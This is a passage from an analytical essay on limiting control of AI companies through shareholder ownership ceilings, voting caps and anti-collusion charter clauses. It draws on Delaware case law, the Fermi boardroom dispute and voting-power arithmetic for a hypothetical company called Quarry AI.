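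The late ceiling would then make the founder harder to remove, even though the founder would gain no votes. Before the ceiling, an outside buyer could have become the largest holder by gathering 31 shares. Now, if the ceiling applies to the shares the buyer would need, the buyer must stop at 15. Two rivals at that limit could only match the founder's 30 votes, and they would need a third to outvote the founder.

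On a literal reading, the exemption attaches to the shares, not the person. Suppose that 60 of Quarry's 100 shares vote for the ceiling, while the founder's 30 and ten belonging to small holders vote against it. The 60 remain subject to the limit even after a sale, if buyers have proper notice. The other 40 are exempt, so the founder could argue for a right to buy the small holders' ten shares and reach 40%. The company would need to know how each share was voted, which is hard to trace once the shares trade on an exchange. The ceiling covers all stock that Quarry issues after adopting it, including any granted to the founder as pay.

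A company that has already issued shares could seek the founder's consent, perhaps by offering several years to sell down to 15% or by letting the founder keep the dividends but not the votes on excess shares. It could also openly exempt the founder. Section 203 did something like this for investors who already held more than 15% at a cutoff date in December 1987. An exemption may be fair when the rules change after people have invested, but the ceiling then will not limit the holder most likely to have control. The exemption should at least end when the founder sells or dies, so that it does not pass to a buyer or an heir. Section 203, by contrast, also exempted people who received the shares from an earlier holder by gift or inheritance.

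AI companies have little time to adopt an ownership ceiling that covers every shareholder. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside investors. A new company could bind its founders and all later buyers to a ceiling from the first day.

### Nominees, funds and derivatives

A simple way to evade an ownership cap is to put shares in the name of a friend, a lawyer or a shell company. The definition of an owner in section 203 already covers this, since it includes anyone who owns stock indirectly or has an understanding with another owner about buying, holding, voting or selling it. But the arrangement is hard to prove, because the friend may have no written contract and may simply know what the real buyer wants.

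Investment funds can openly separate the money from the votes. An investor might put money into five funds that each own 8% of Quarry and have their own manager. If the managers decide how to vote, the investor has bought a financial interest in up to 40% of the company without clearly owning more than the limit. If the investor can direct the funds' votes, the whole 40% should count toward the limit. Vehicles like the one through which Wei Dai could have invested in Anthropic might use either arrangement.

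Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, are harder to classify. An option to buy shares counts as ownership under section 203, even if the holder must wait years to use it. A cash-settled swap gives no right to buy shares. Instead, a bank pays the investor any rise in the share price plus dividends, and the investor pays the bank any fall plus interest. The investor gains or loses money as if it owned the shares, while the bank usually buys actual shares to cover its own risk.

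Quarry's state fund holds 10 shares and would like 30. It could sign swaps on 20 more with four banks, each of which would buy five shares from small holders. Each bank would stay well below a 15% ceiling, and the fund would still have only its original ten votes. But when the swaps ended, the banks would no longer need their 20 shares, and the fund would be an obvious buyer. It could go from 10% to 30% in a day. Even before then, if the banks chose not to vote, only 80 votes would remain, and the fund would need fewer allies to win.

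Under section 203, the company would probably have to prove that the fund and the banks had an understanding about the shares, or persuade a court that the fund was already their beneficial owner, a term the section doesn't define. A charter could avoid this argument by counting every share whose price risk a holder bears. But that test would miss an investor who keeps the votes on 15% of the stock while using other contracts to shed the risk. The safer test counts the larger of the holder's votes and its financial exposure.

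A wide test creates both legal and practical problems. Section 202 authorises limits on the securities that a person owns, and a swap holder could argue that it owns none. The company would then have to rely on the section's final provision, which permits any other lawful restriction. It would also have to find out about private contracts between investors and banks, so the duty to declare interests needs to cover swaps as well as shares.

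### Poison pills as ceilings

If the charter sets no ownership ceiling, the directors can create a similar barrier with a poison pill. The board sets a threshold, and if a shareholder crosses it, all the others can acquire new shares at a discount or for free. Suppose the threshold is 15% and an outsider buys 20 of Quarry's 100 shares. If the other shareholders then receive one new share for each of their 80, the total rises to 180 and the outsider's stake falls from 20% to about 11%.

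The outsider keeps all 20 shares. A pill dilutes a holder without forbidding anyone to own or sell stock, so it avoids the problem of binding shares issued earlier. In principle it could apply to Quarry's founder, whose 30% would fall to 17.6% if the owners of the other 70 shares received one new share for each one they held. But the board would have to adopt such a pill, and its members may owe their seats to the founder.

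A poison pill gives the directors more discretion than a fixed ceiling does. They can adopt it after a challenger appears, set the threshold just above a friendly holder's stake and withdraw it for a buyer they prefer. It can stop an outsider from gaining control cheaply, but it does not disperse control that someone already has. A charter ceiling can be more even-handed if it applies automatically, because neither the directors nor a large holder can decide later who must obey it.

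### Why tax law produces ceilings

Delaware law is especially favourable to ceilings that protect a tax benefit or help a company comply with a law or regulation. Section 202 conclusively presumes that such a ceiling has a reasonable purpose, so a shareholder cannot win by arguing that the company had no good reason for it. The protected tax benefits include preserving past losses that a company can use to reduce future tax, and qualifying as a real-estate investment trust (REIT), a property company that can largely avoid corporate income tax by paying out its profits to shareholders.

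Preventing any one party from controlling a powerful technology is not among the purposes on the list. A general ceiling at an AI company could still be valid, because section 202 permits a company to require approval for the amount that anyone owns. It also permits a company to ban ownership by designated people or groups, such as competitors or foreign governments, if the choice is "not manifestly unreasonable". However, a challenger would have more grounds to contest the ceiling than in a tax case. If a government required dispersed ownership for running a large AI model or data centre, the company's ceiling would gain the stronger protection, because its purpose would be to comply with the law.

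Data centres are property, so some of their owners can seek REIT status, as Fermi planned to do. Bloomberg's *Rick Perry's Energy REIT Fermi Seeks Up to $550 Million in IPO* (2025) described it as a REIT before it began trading. A REIT must satisfy the "5/50" rule, which Neugebauer describes as barring the five largest shareholders who are individuals from together owning more than 50% of the company.

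A REIT can meet the rule by limiting every individual to 10%, since five such holders would own exactly half. A founder with a larger stake leaves less for the other large holders. The next four can average 6.5% each if the founder owns 24%, but only 2.5% each if the founder owns 40%.

Two founding families held large stakes in Fermi. According to figures Neugebauer cites, he and Griffin Perry together held about 46% of the stock around the time of the IPO. If three other individuals had each held a little over 1%, the top five would together have owned more than half.

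### The fight at Fermi

Fermi's board removed Neugebauer as chief executive on 17 April 2026 and later dismissed him for cause. He wanted shareholders to elect new directors who would explore a sale of the company. In *Toby Neugebauer Calls a Special Meeting to Unlock Maximum Value* (2026), he announced a meeting for 29 May, which he said he had called on the day of his removal, while he was still chief executive. He said his family and executives who had left since his removal together held about 40%, which is why some accounts give his bloc a much higher figure than the 24% in his own filing.

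The board rejected the meeting as invalid and invoked the ceiling. In its reply on 5 May, Fermi (2026) told shareholders that its charter contained several provisions to protect its REIT status. One would let the company redeem enough of Neugebauer's shares to reduce his stake "materially". Another barred him, his family and his affiliates from buying more stock, and barred any new shareholder from accumulating more than 2.5%. Fermi did not explain that number. If one individual owned 40%, the tax rule would leave 2.5% for each of four others, but the match may be a coincidence, because Neugebauer's 40% bloc included several unrelated people.

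Neugebauer saw the redemption clause as a threat to confiscate his family's shares. A week later he said the family would give a percentage of its stock to foundations and charities, which he thought would solve the 5/50 problem. He also argued that the rule would bind Fermi only some time after it formally elected REIT status, and that an election for 2025 or 2026 would serve no material tax purpose. The tax argument has some force, because Fermi had little income to shelter. Quartr's *Fermi (FRMI) Q4 2025 earnings summary* shows that the company expected no revenue from tenants until 2027.

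His gift would have reduced his family's ownership, but its effect on control would have depended on who voted the shares afterwards. An independent charity might have sided with the board, but a family-run foundation might have voted the shares exactly as the family had. The announcement did not include the recipients or the percentage.

According to the company, the charter limits stopped Neugebauer from buying a majority and a new ally from building a large stake to help him. They would also have stopped a hostile bidder, which mattered because Neugebauer wanted a sale and the directors thought an immediate one would bring too low a price. A tax rule had given the board a strong defence against unwanted buyers.

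The limits still let Neugebauer vote the shares he already had and ask other holders for support. According to a June letter from Fermi (2026), he needed the support of holders of 50.1% of the stock to call a special meeting, and he and his affiliates still held about 40%. If all his affiliates supported him, he needed about one in six of the remaining shares.

Neugebauer suspended the campaign on 3 July. In *Neugebauer Suspends Current Proxy Campaign* (2026), he claimed that more than 70% of the votes recorded so far supported a meeting, and blamed a judge's late withdrawal from the case for upsetting his timetable. If holders of 57% of the stock had responded, a united 40% bloc would have supplied 70% of the responses by itself. The figure also covers only those who responded, so it doesn't show support from 50.1% of all the shares.

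On 13 May, the day after Neugebauer offered to give shares away, the directors gave themselves a stronger defence than the ceiling by changing the bylaws without a shareholder vote. Shareholders would need 70% of all outstanding shares to expand the board or change the method for amending the bylaws, while the directors could change the same rules by a simple majority. Neugebauer's bloc would have to win the votes of half of all the other shares, and shares whose owners didn't vote would in effect count against it.

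On 11 August the directors also decided that a board candidate would need a majority of all outstanding shares, so an unvoted share would count as a vote against. This rule hurt their own side at the annual meeting on 30 October. Rick Perry had the support of 38.9% of outstanding shares, according to Neugebauer's figures, and the other director up for election also fell short. The company says both won a majority of the votes cast, The Texas Tribune reports.

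The ownership ceiling froze Neugebauer's stake but left it large enough to deny a director the required majority. When holders of about a quarter of the stock withhold support, a candidate needs two-thirds of the remaining shares. Perry would have passed 50% if Neugebauer's family had voted its shares for him. Fermi accuses Neugebauer of breaking a founders' agreement that required him to support Perry, while Neugebauer says the conditions for that duty were no longer met.

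It did not let him remove that director. Perry and his colleague remain on the board until shareholders elect successors, who must meet the same high threshold. A high threshold mainly burdens people who want to replace incumbents if the incumbents keep their seats after losing.

In September, Neugebauer sued three directors, alleging that they had coordinated to consolidate control and limit shareholders' rights, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fermi’s Largest Shareholder Renews Push For Immediate Sale*. Fermi dropped a related suit in Texas after the court allowed him to obtain evidence from the company. But the Texas Business Court dismissed his challenge to the 70% bylaw, as he announced on 20 November in *Texas Court Ruling on Fermi's 70/30 Boardroom Maneuver Is a Loss* (2026). He plans to appeal.

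He still described himself as Fermi's largest shareholder that day, so the redemption clause had not ended his lead. Since Fermi could choose whether to use the clause, it served as a threat in the dispute between the founder and the board. For a ceiling to disperse control rather than help whichever side controls the board, a company would have to make the remedy automatic and apply it to founders from the start.

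## Voting caps

Under a voting cap, Fermi's largest shareholder could have kept buying stock, but the shares above the limit would have earned him dividends but no votes. Nobody has to sell, so the charter needs no forced-sale price, deadline or trustee. A founder may therefore accept a cap more readily than an ownership ceiling. However, the holder keeps the excess shares and has a lasting reason to look for ways to vote them.

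### Hard caps, sliding scales and square roots

A hard cap limits a holder's votes to a fixed number or percentage. Under a sliding scale, each share above a threshold carries less than one vote. Square-root voting, proposed in the forum post about Anthropic, is a smoother version of the sliding scale.

The Providence and Worcester, a small New England railroad, had restricted large shareholders' votes in two ways since 1844. Each shareholder had one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that, and nobody could vote more than a quarter of the company's stock. By the 1970s the largest shareholder was Penn Central, a bankrupt railroad with a competing line, which owned 9,551 of the 35,000 shares, or about 27%. According to *Baker v. Providence & Worcester Company* (Quillen, 1976), the first court ruling on the charter, this stake carried only 485 votes,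 about 3% of the total. Penn Central could vote only 8,750 of its shares, which gave it 50 votes for the first 50 and 435 for the other 8,700.

The order of the two steps matters because, if the quarter limit had applied to votes after the scale had reduced them, a holder would have needed about 174,000 shares to reach it, five times as many as existed. Thresholds set as fixed share numbers also go out of date. In 1972 the railroad's shareholders approved a plan to multiply the stock by 20, and the plan had to raise the thresholds in proportion. Otherwise someone with 50 votes on 50 old shares would have had only 97 votes on the 1,000 new ones. Square-root voting avoids this problem, because a stock split multiplies everyone's votes by the same factor.

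At Quarry AI, the founder has 30 of the 100 shares, the cloud supplier 15 and the state fund 10. A hard cap of ten votes would give these three large holders equal votes. A scale that gave one vote for each of the first five shares and one for every five after that would preserve their order, with ten votes for the founder, seven for the supplier and six for the fund. Square-root voting would reduce their votes further, to about 5.5, 3.9 and 3.2.

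### Ten per cent of which votes

A charter that limits each holder to "10% of the votes" can mean at least two things. If it means 10% of the votes that all issued shares would normally carry, each of Quarry's three large holders may cast ten votes. But the cap removes 25 votes, leaving 75, so each of the three has 13.3% of the remaining votes.

To hold everyone to 10% of the votes actually counted, the company has to solve a small equation. Suppose that *k* holders are over the limit and cast *v* votes each, while everyone else casts *R* votes between them. The total is *kv* + *R*. If each capped holder may have a fraction *c* of that total, then *v* = *c*(*kv* + *R*), which rearranges to:

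*v* = *cR* / (1 − *kc*)

For Quarry, *c* is 10%, *k* is 3 and *R* is 45. Each large holder gets 4.5 / 0.7, or about 6.43, of the 64.3 votes. The state fund loses more than a third of its votes even though it never owned more than 10% of the stock.

The formula works only while *kc* is less than 1, and a capped holder can't receive more votes than it has shares. A 10% limit of this kind also needs at least ten voters. If three investors own an entire start-up, at least one of them must have at least a third of any vote, so a young company would have to delay the cap or set it higher until more investors held its stock.

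Turnout also affects the two versions differently. Suppose a company has 100 shares, four holders with 10 shares each vote together, and the owners of 70 shares take part. A cap of 10% of issued votes does not reduce the four holders' votes, so they cast 40 of the 70 votes, or 57%, and win. They would win at any turnout below 80%. If each of the four owned 15 shares, the cap would remove 20 of their votes, leaving 80 votes in total. They would then have 40 of those 80 even if every shareholder voted, and one more vote would give them a majority.

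A cap on votes counted prevents this. In the meeting with 70% turnout, the other shareholders cast 30 votes and the formula gives the four large holders five votes each, so together they have 20 of 50. A majority takes at least six holders, whatever the turnout.

The drawback is that the cap can produce strange results at poorly attended meetings. If only 15 of Quarry's small holders voted, the founder's 30 shares would carry only 2.14 votes, and nobody could know that number until the polls closed. A company could soften the effect by using whichever base gave the large holders more votes, but it would then lose the guarantee against four allies when turnout is low.

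### Fewer votes and more power

Capping one shareholder's votes changes the voting power of all the others. *De Facto Control* (Geronimo, 2017), a study of Philippine limits on foreign ownership, illustrates this with three shareholders who have 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes. A resolution needs more than half the votes, so the largest holder needs the support of either one of the others. Those two cannot pass a resolution without the largest holder, so the 1% holder is as useful an ally as the 49% holder.

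The Banzhaf power index, like the measure Zytnick used, counts how often a holder would decide the result across all combinations of the others' votes. In Geronimo's example, the index is 75% for the largest holder and 25% for each of the other two. A foreign investor with the 1% stake would be well under a 20% limit on foreign ownership but would still decide the result in a quarter of the combinations.

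For Quarry, the index gives the following results if every shareholder votes and a simple majority of the available votes decides:

| Rule | Founder | Cloud supplier | State fund | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 30 votes, decisive 88% of the time | 15 votes, 12% | 10 votes, 12% | 100 |
| Hard cap at 10% of issued votes | 10 votes, 47% | 10 votes, 47% | 10 votes, 47% | 75 |
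| Hard cap at 10% of votes counted | 6.4 votes, 41% | 6.4 votes, 41% | 6.4 votes, 41% | 64.3 |
| Sliding scale | 10 votes, 59% | 7 votes, 36% | 6 votes, 32% | 68 |
| Square root | 5.5 votes, 44% | 3.9 votes, 34% | 3.2 votes, 25% | 57.5 |

Without a cap, the supplier and the fund have almost identical power, although the supplier has 50% more votes. Their votes matter mainly when the founder opposes them or needs a few more votes to win. The hard cap on issued votes removes a third of the supplier's votes but makes it decisive about four times as often. The fund gains as much power, even though its shareholding doesn't change. Every version in the table weakens the founder and strengthens the other two large holders.

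If any two of the three large holders always voted together, they would undo this. Under the cap on issued votes, they would have 20 of the 75 votes and be decisive 93% of the time, more often than the founder was before the cap.

These percentages again treat every combination as equally likely, which isn't true of real shareholders' votes. But a different measure changes in the same direction. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2009) divides the square of each holder's percentage of a company by the sum of all holders' squares, so the control attributed to a holder depends on the size of the other stakes. If this measure is applied to votes, Quarry's founder falls from 71% of control to 29% under the hard cap on issued votes, and the fund rises from 8% to 29%.

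Glattfelder and Battiston applied the measure to the stock markets of 48 countries, using ownership data from early 2007. In the English-speaking countries, many shareholders tended to share control of each company, but a very small number of shareholders held much of the control over the market as a whole. A voting cap would not address this market-wide concentration, because a 10% cap would not affect an investor with 8% of every large AI company.

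### What large holders know

One argument for giving a large holder all its votes is that it has the most at stake and may be the best informed. *Voting in Shareholders Meetings* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine the claim about information. In the model, managers put a proposal to shareholders, such as a merger, that is equally likely to be good or bad for the company. Each shareholder has a private clue about which it is. Some clues are much more reliable than others, but no shareholder can see how reliable another's is.

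With ordinary ballots, two small shareholders with equal stakes count equally, even if one is nearly guessing and the other is almost certain. Bouton and colleagues prove that shareholders choose better when they have a wider range of ballots, because they can match the weight of their vote to their confidence. If they can cast any fraction of a vote, the meeting can make the best possible use of everyone's information. This holds for any distribution of votes, as long as every shareholder has at least one. Even under a rule of one vote per person, a shareholder with a weak hunch could cast 0.1 of a vote and leave the decision to those who knew more.

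A cap therefore need not waste a large holder's knowledge if votes can be fractional, but it may waste some if votes must be whole. Quarry's founder can now cast from one to 30 votes for a proposal, and a hard cap would remove the upper two-thirds of that range.

Their second result, however, is that shareholders can sometimes do better with a cruder voting system, because managers choose which proposals to put forward. A manager who shares the shareholders' interests screens proposals less carefully when shareholders vote well, since they can be trusted to reject a bad one. A manager who wants the deal regardless, but would be embarrassed by a defeat, may hold back more bad proposals when voting is cruder and rejection more likely.

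The basic model assumes that nearly all shareholders want the same thing and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. The main result still holds with some partisans. But people usually want a cap because a large holder's interests differ from the company's. Quarry's supplier may know that a long contract at a high price is bad for Quarry and vote for it anyway. The theory weakens one objection to caps, but it does not show that a capped company would be better governed. Whether such companies are worth more or less to investors is a separate, empirical question.

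### Delaware's tests

Penn Central's trustees in bankruptcy sued to recover the votes the railroad had lost under the cap, and Quillen agreed with them in 1976. Delaware law lets a company create classes of stock with different voting rights, but he read it as forbidding different voting rights for shareholders within one class.

The state's Supreme Court reversed him the next year. In *Providence & Worcester v. Baker*, Chief Justice Herrmann reasoned that the charter limited the shareholder's voting rights without changing the voting power of the stock, because the same share would carry a full vote again if a smaller shareholder owned it. He relied on the section of the statute that gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and found no sign that lawmakers had meant to prohibit caps. Delaware had chartered several companies with similar rules in the nineteenth century,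 including the Farmers Bank of Delaware.

Voting caps have been lawful in Delaware ever since, but the reasoning has changed. In 2022 a shareholder of Bumble, the dating-app company, challenged a charter that gave ten votes per share to "principal stockholders" and one to everyone else. The two principal stockholders, founder Whitney Wolfe Herd and the investment firm Blackstone, together had 92.2% of the votes. The shareholder argued that *Providence* allowed limits on a holder's votes but not extra votes for selected holders of the same class.

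In *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.*, Laster (2023) upheld the charter. He thought *Providence* had reached the right result but relied on a distinction that made no sense, because any rule about how many votes a holder may cast is also a rule about how many votes its shares carry. In his view, all shares of a class must be subject to the same formula, but the formula may give different results for different owners. Since 1983 the statute has expressly allowed voting rights to depend on facts outside the charter, and the owner's identity is such a fact. Laster found support in two cases decided after *Providence*. One upheld ten votes per share for shares that an owner had held for three years, and the other upheld one vote per shareholder, whatever the size of the stake.

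The disagreement about reasoning can affect how a company calculates a majority. If a cap limits the holder but leaves the stock unchanged, as Herrmann wrote, the votes the holder cannot cast may still count in the total. Under a hard cap, Quarry would have 75 usable votes and would need 51 of them, or 68%, to pass anything that required a majority of all outstanding votes. If the charter required 75% of the issued shares for an amendment, all 48 shareholders would have to agree, so the owner of a single share could block it.

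Laster saw this problem and doubted that the railroad had intended it. On his reading, the cap reduces the votes that the shares carry and therefore the total, so a majority at Quarry is 38 of 75. The statute supports him on its own thresholds, which refer to proportions of votes when shares carry more or less than one vote each. A company that writes its own supermajority into the charter should state which total it means.

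Laster's approach gives drafters great freedom, even to defeat a cap's purpose. When the shareholder's lawyers asked whether a charter could give ten votes per share to Amy, Bob and Charlotte by name and one to everybody else, Laster answered that the statute would permit it. An AI company could therefore cap every shareholder except its founders at 10% and still describe the result as a limit on control. The remaining protection is that Delaware courts test corporate decisions for legality and then for fairness. The Bumble case concerned only legality, and Laster expressed no view on when voting rights that depend on identity might be unfair.

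### Caps before and after a listing

Because of stock exchange rules, the timing of a voting cap matters almost as much as the timing of an ownership ceiling. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2008), the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange and the NASD, the dealers' association behind Nasdaq, agreed on a uniform voting rights policy in 1994. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had suggested it.

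Under the policy, a listed company may not "disparately" reduce or restrict the votes of existing public shareholders through any corporate action or issue of stock. The Nasdaq version, in the Federal Register (1994), gives examples of such actions, including capped voting plans, new super-voting stock and plans that give more votes to long-term holders. The New York Stock Exchange's rule, which LexBlog quotes, has nearly identical wording.

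The policy protects people who already own publicly traded shares. Its wording allows a company to write a cap into its charter before listing, because public investors then buy shares that were limited from the start. Adding the same cap after listing would take votes from some existing holders and not others. Delaware law might permit this, but the company would risk being delisted. A cap that the founders adopt before listing and that takes effect several years later is probably permitted, though a large investor who lost votes on that date would probably argue otherwise.

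Anthropic and SpaceX have therefore probably missed the chance to cap all their shareholders' votes by an ordinary charter amendment, but OpenAI still has that chance if it is still private. The timing also favours founders. Anthropic, for example, added its founder share before it listed. LexBlog contrasts the New York rule with a company whose controlling shareholder, CEG, sells stock while a voting trust keeps its votes at 55%.

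Stock exchanges consider the details of a change to voting rights. In one published interpretation, the NYSE allowed a company to offer its shareholders lower-vote stock in exchange for their common shares. Under the transaction, the controlling shareholder would also exchange its own shares, reducing its voting power accordingly. The exchanges may therefore be more receptive to a change that reduces the dominant holder's votes than to one that increases them, but a single ruling on an exchange offer is weak evidence that they would allow a compulsory cap.

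A large shareholder of a listed company could also agree by contract to leave some of its votes unused, so that nobody loses votes without consenting. But Laster warns that a private promise does not change how many votes the shares carry. If a holder of a million shares promises not to vote 900,000 of them, all million still count towards the total whenever a decision needs a majority of the outstanding votes. If Quarry's founder promised to cast only ten votes, the other 20 would in effect count against every such proposal.

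### Why early companies limited votes

Limits on large shareholders' votes were once common. Herrmann's opinion traces them to the common-law rule of one vote per shareholder. American legislatures at first capped the votes of large holders by statute and later turned to one vote per share. Delaware's 1883 law let companies decide in their bylaws how many shares entitled a holder to a vote. Its 1897 constitution gave shareholders one vote per share in director elections. The state removed that clause within a few years and adopted the default rule that still applies.

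Historians disagree about the purpose of the early limits. On one account, they protected small investors, who then had little legal protection against a controlling shareholder. Hansmann and Pargendler (2013), in *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights*, argue that the limits protected shareholders as customers. Many companies that used them were local monopolies in transport, banking or insurance, and their main shareholders were the merchants, farmers and landowners who needed the service. They often bought shares to get a bridge or a bank built, and expected little profit. The voting limits kept the company out of the hands of a monopolist or a competitor who might overcharge them.

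Penn Central's fight with the Providence and Worcester fits this account closely, although it came more than a century after the smaller railroad adopted its charter. Federal regulators had agreed to include the Providence and Worcester in Penn Central's operation on condition that it adopt one vote per share, which would have let Penn Central dominate it. The Providence and Worcester withdrew from the plan, and in 1973 it began to run its own trains for the first time in about 80 years. Of the 87 shareholders with more than 50 shares, all of whom lost votes under the scale, 66 voted in 1972 to keep the restrictions and two voted against. Quillen noted that some of these shareholders also had a less public-spirited motive, because the cap on Penn Central helped them keep control themselves.

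If Hansmann and Pargendler are right, voting caps faded because shareholders and customers had become different people by the late nineteenth century. An investor in a toll bridge company who never crosses the bridge has no reason to give up votes to keep the toll low. Most buyers of AI stock are in a similar position. A data centre owned jointly by the AI companies that rent its computers would be closer to the old bridge companies, since each owner would fear that a rival might take control and cut off its supply.

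*Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (Haan, 2024) offers another explanation, based on proxy voting. Early courts generally expected shareholders to attend in person unless the law or the charter allowed otherwise. As investors spread across the country, proxies became normal, and managers collected them in large numbers from small shareholders. Wealthy investors then wanted a full vote for every share to offset the managers' bloc. Several states tried a different remedy and barred officers or directors from voting other people's shares, in some cases with criminal penalties. Most restrictions on proxies disappeared in the last quarter of the century.

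Reviving voting caps could let managers control votes through proxies. According to Haan, the Providence and Worcester's quarter limit did not apply to votes that a shareholder cast as a proxy for others, so a manager with few shares could in principle have voted more stock than Penn Central. At Quarry, the 45 small holders cannot win a vote by themselves under one vote per share. Under a hard cap they have 45 of 75 votes, and managers who collected proxies from 38 of them could outvote the founder, the supplier and the fund combined. A charter could revive the old remedy of forbidding managers to vote shareholders' proxies at their own discretion, or it could count those proxies towards the cap.

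### Splitting shares among friends

The oldest way around a voting cap is to divide the shares among people who will vote the same way. Under the Providence and Worcester's voting scale, 1,000 shares carried 97 votes if one person held them but 1,000 votes if they were split equally among 20 people. Eleven friends with 50 shares each could outvote Penn Central, which held 9,551 shares. Penn Central's trustees complained that numerous shareholders had large interests in the railroad "fragmented into small blocks", which would have let those shareholders avoid the limit that applied to Penn Central.

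Square-root voting is even more vulnerable to splitting, because dividing a stake of any size increases its votes. A holder who divides a stake equally among *n* accounts multiplies its votes by the square root of *n*, so four accounts double them. Quarry's founder, who has 30 shares, could go from 5.5 votes to 30 by putting each share in a separate name. Under a hard cap of ten votes, the founder would need only three names to get 30 votes.

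Modern caps, like ownership ceilings, add up the shares of affiliates, but votes above the limit can still be counted, as a long dispute at a small Missouri bank shows. The charter of its holding company, CCSB Financial, stops anyone who owns more than 10% of the stock from voting the excess. The company adopted the cap in 2002 as a defence against hostile takeovers. McCormick (2022), in *Totta v. CCSB Financial Corp*, records that the directors had never applied it before 2020, even though at least one holder had voted more than the limit. That may be typical, as JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Board’s Decision To Apply 10% Voting Limitation* describes such caps as rarely used at meetings.

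David Johnson, an investor, had been trying for years to put his own candidates on the board. In 2019 the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City wrote to him that it understood he had transferred 30,000 shares to another company to bypass the cap. The board learned of this letter only during the later lawsuit. In November 2020, shortly before the date that fixed who could vote at the next meeting, Johnson sold 19,500 shares at the market price to a company owned by a longtime friend, David Watson, whose son was one of Johnson's three candidates. The sale left Johnson with 73,948 shares, 359 below the limit.

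The bank's chief executive, Mario Usera, was also gathering shares for his side. Over about four years he arranged 23 purchases of stock by the company, its directors and officers, or their relatives. He kept a list of supporters with a running calculation of how many more shares they needed for control. But he reported more than 10% in his own name, and the cap removed 4,134 of the votes for him and his two running mates.

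On the morning of the meeting, the directors decided that Johnson, Watson and others were acting together. They told the election inspector to ignore 37,416 votes for Johnson's candidates, and Usera's side won. The charter made the board's good-faith decisions about the cap "conclusive and binding". In *CCSB Financial Corp. v. Totta*, Seitz (2023) held for the Delaware Supreme Court that this clause could not protect directors who had breached their duty of loyalty. He upheld McCormick's findings that the shareholders were not acting together and that the directors had wrongly interfered in their own election.

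With Watson's 37,175 votes restored, Johnson's candidates had 360,034 votes and the incumbents 359,336. The cap had decided the election, but not as the directors intended. If the company had counted the votes without a cap, the incumbents would have won by about 3,200. If Johnson had kept the 19,500 shares in his own name, he would have lost about 19,100 votes to the cap, and his candidates would have lost the election.

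## Clauses that void collusive votes

Six allies with 9% each can control a company that has a 10% voting cap, unless it also has an anti-collusion clause. Under such a clause, somebody has to decide who has agreed with whom, often with little evidence and a few days before a vote. CCSB's directors got that judgement wrong, and any company that limits votes may face it.

Lawyers say shareholders are "acting in concert" when they cooperate to gain or use control. The American and French rules on concert mainly govern disclosure and takeovers, and may require a group to file a form or make an offer for the whole company. A charter clause instead takes away votes, so applying it by mistake can change who runs the company.

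### From written pacts to voting alike

If Quarry AI's founder and cloud supplier sign an agreement to support the same board candidates, the agreement is easy to prove. If they reach the same understanding over dinner, they leave no record of it. They may also vote the same way without ever speaking, because each knows what the other wants.

Under American disclosure law, investors count as a group only if they have an agreement. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act makes investors report a stake of more than 5% in a listed company, with lighter rules for passive investors. *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (McCormick, 2021) explains that the agreement can be to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling the stock. Three funds with 2% each would therefore have to report a joint 6% stake if they agreed to vote together, but not if they only compared opinions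 of the chief executive and then decided separately how to vote. Some hedge funds deliberately pursue the same company in parallel without making an agreement, a tactic known as a "wolf pack".

Acting in concert can be much more expensive in France. In 2007, a shareholder that reached one-third of a company had to make a formal takeover offer, according to KHL's *Sacyr to sell Eiffage stake* (2008), and the regulator counted allies' shares together. Two investors with 20% each could keep their stakes indefinitely if they acted independently, but might have to offer to buy out the other shareholders if they were allies.

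A charter could go beyond both rules and treat voting alike as collusion, so that secret agreements don't go unpunished, but shareholders often vote alike by chance. Suppose Quarry's 45 small holders each toss a coin to vote on ten proposals. Any two of them have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on all ten, but there are 990 pairs, so about one pair will match by luck. Real votes are more lopsided. If each holder independently supports the managers 90% of the time, about 136 pairs will match on all ten proposals. Institutions that follow the same proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote, will match even more often. Voting records can therefore help a company decide where to look for collusion, but they are poor proof of it.

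### One shared cap or no votes at all

A company that finds collusion can apply one cap to the colluders' combined shares or cancel all their votes. Under a hard cap of ten votes per holder, Quarry's founder and supplier would normally cast 20 of the 75 available votes. If they colluded, a shared cap would leave them with ten of 65. If Quarry cancelled their votes, only the other holders' 55 would remain. The state fund's share of the vote would then rise from 13% to 18%, so rivals have a motive to allege collusion.

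The shared cap restricts small shareholders less than cancellation does. Nine of them could plan a joint campaign and keep all nine votes under the shared cap, but would lose them all under cancellation. Even under the shared cap, 20 small holders who united against the founder would lose half their votes.

A shared cap doesn't deter an owner from hiding shares. Suppose the cap is ten votes and the founder puts 30 shares in three friends' names. The founder casts 30 votes if nobody notices and ten if somebody does. It would have had ten by obeying the charter, so it has nothing to lose by trying. With cancellation, a founder who is caught has no votes. Even then, a founder who cares only about the average number of votes does better by cheating if the chance of detection is below two-thirds.

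A charter could combine the two remedies by punishing concealment more than cooperation. Holders who declared an agreement before the meeting would share one cap, while holders who hid one would lose all their votes. Declarations would also give the company evidence that is easy to collect, because a false declaration is easier to prove than a shared intention. The rule would not deter holders who are confident that nobody will find out.

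### The clause at Intercontinental Exchange

Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has a shared cap on votes. Its *Eighth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2026), in force since 28 August, bars anyone from casting more than 10% of the outstanding votes, alone or with "related persons". The company disregards any votes above the limit.

Related persons include affiliates, relatives who share a home, and a company's own directors and executive officers. They also include anyone with whom a holder has an agreement, arrangement or understanding, written or not, to act together in acquiring, voting, holding or disposing of the stock. Voting alike without such an understanding doesn't make holders related persons.

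A second limit covers agreements not to vote. A shareholder with exactly 10% of a company could gain influence without casting more votes by persuading others to abstain. The charter therefore excludes shares covered by such an agreement from the total and recalculates the 10%. If Quarry had the same rule and its state fund arranged for 40 small holders to abstain, only 60 votes would remain and the fund could cast six instead of its usual ten.

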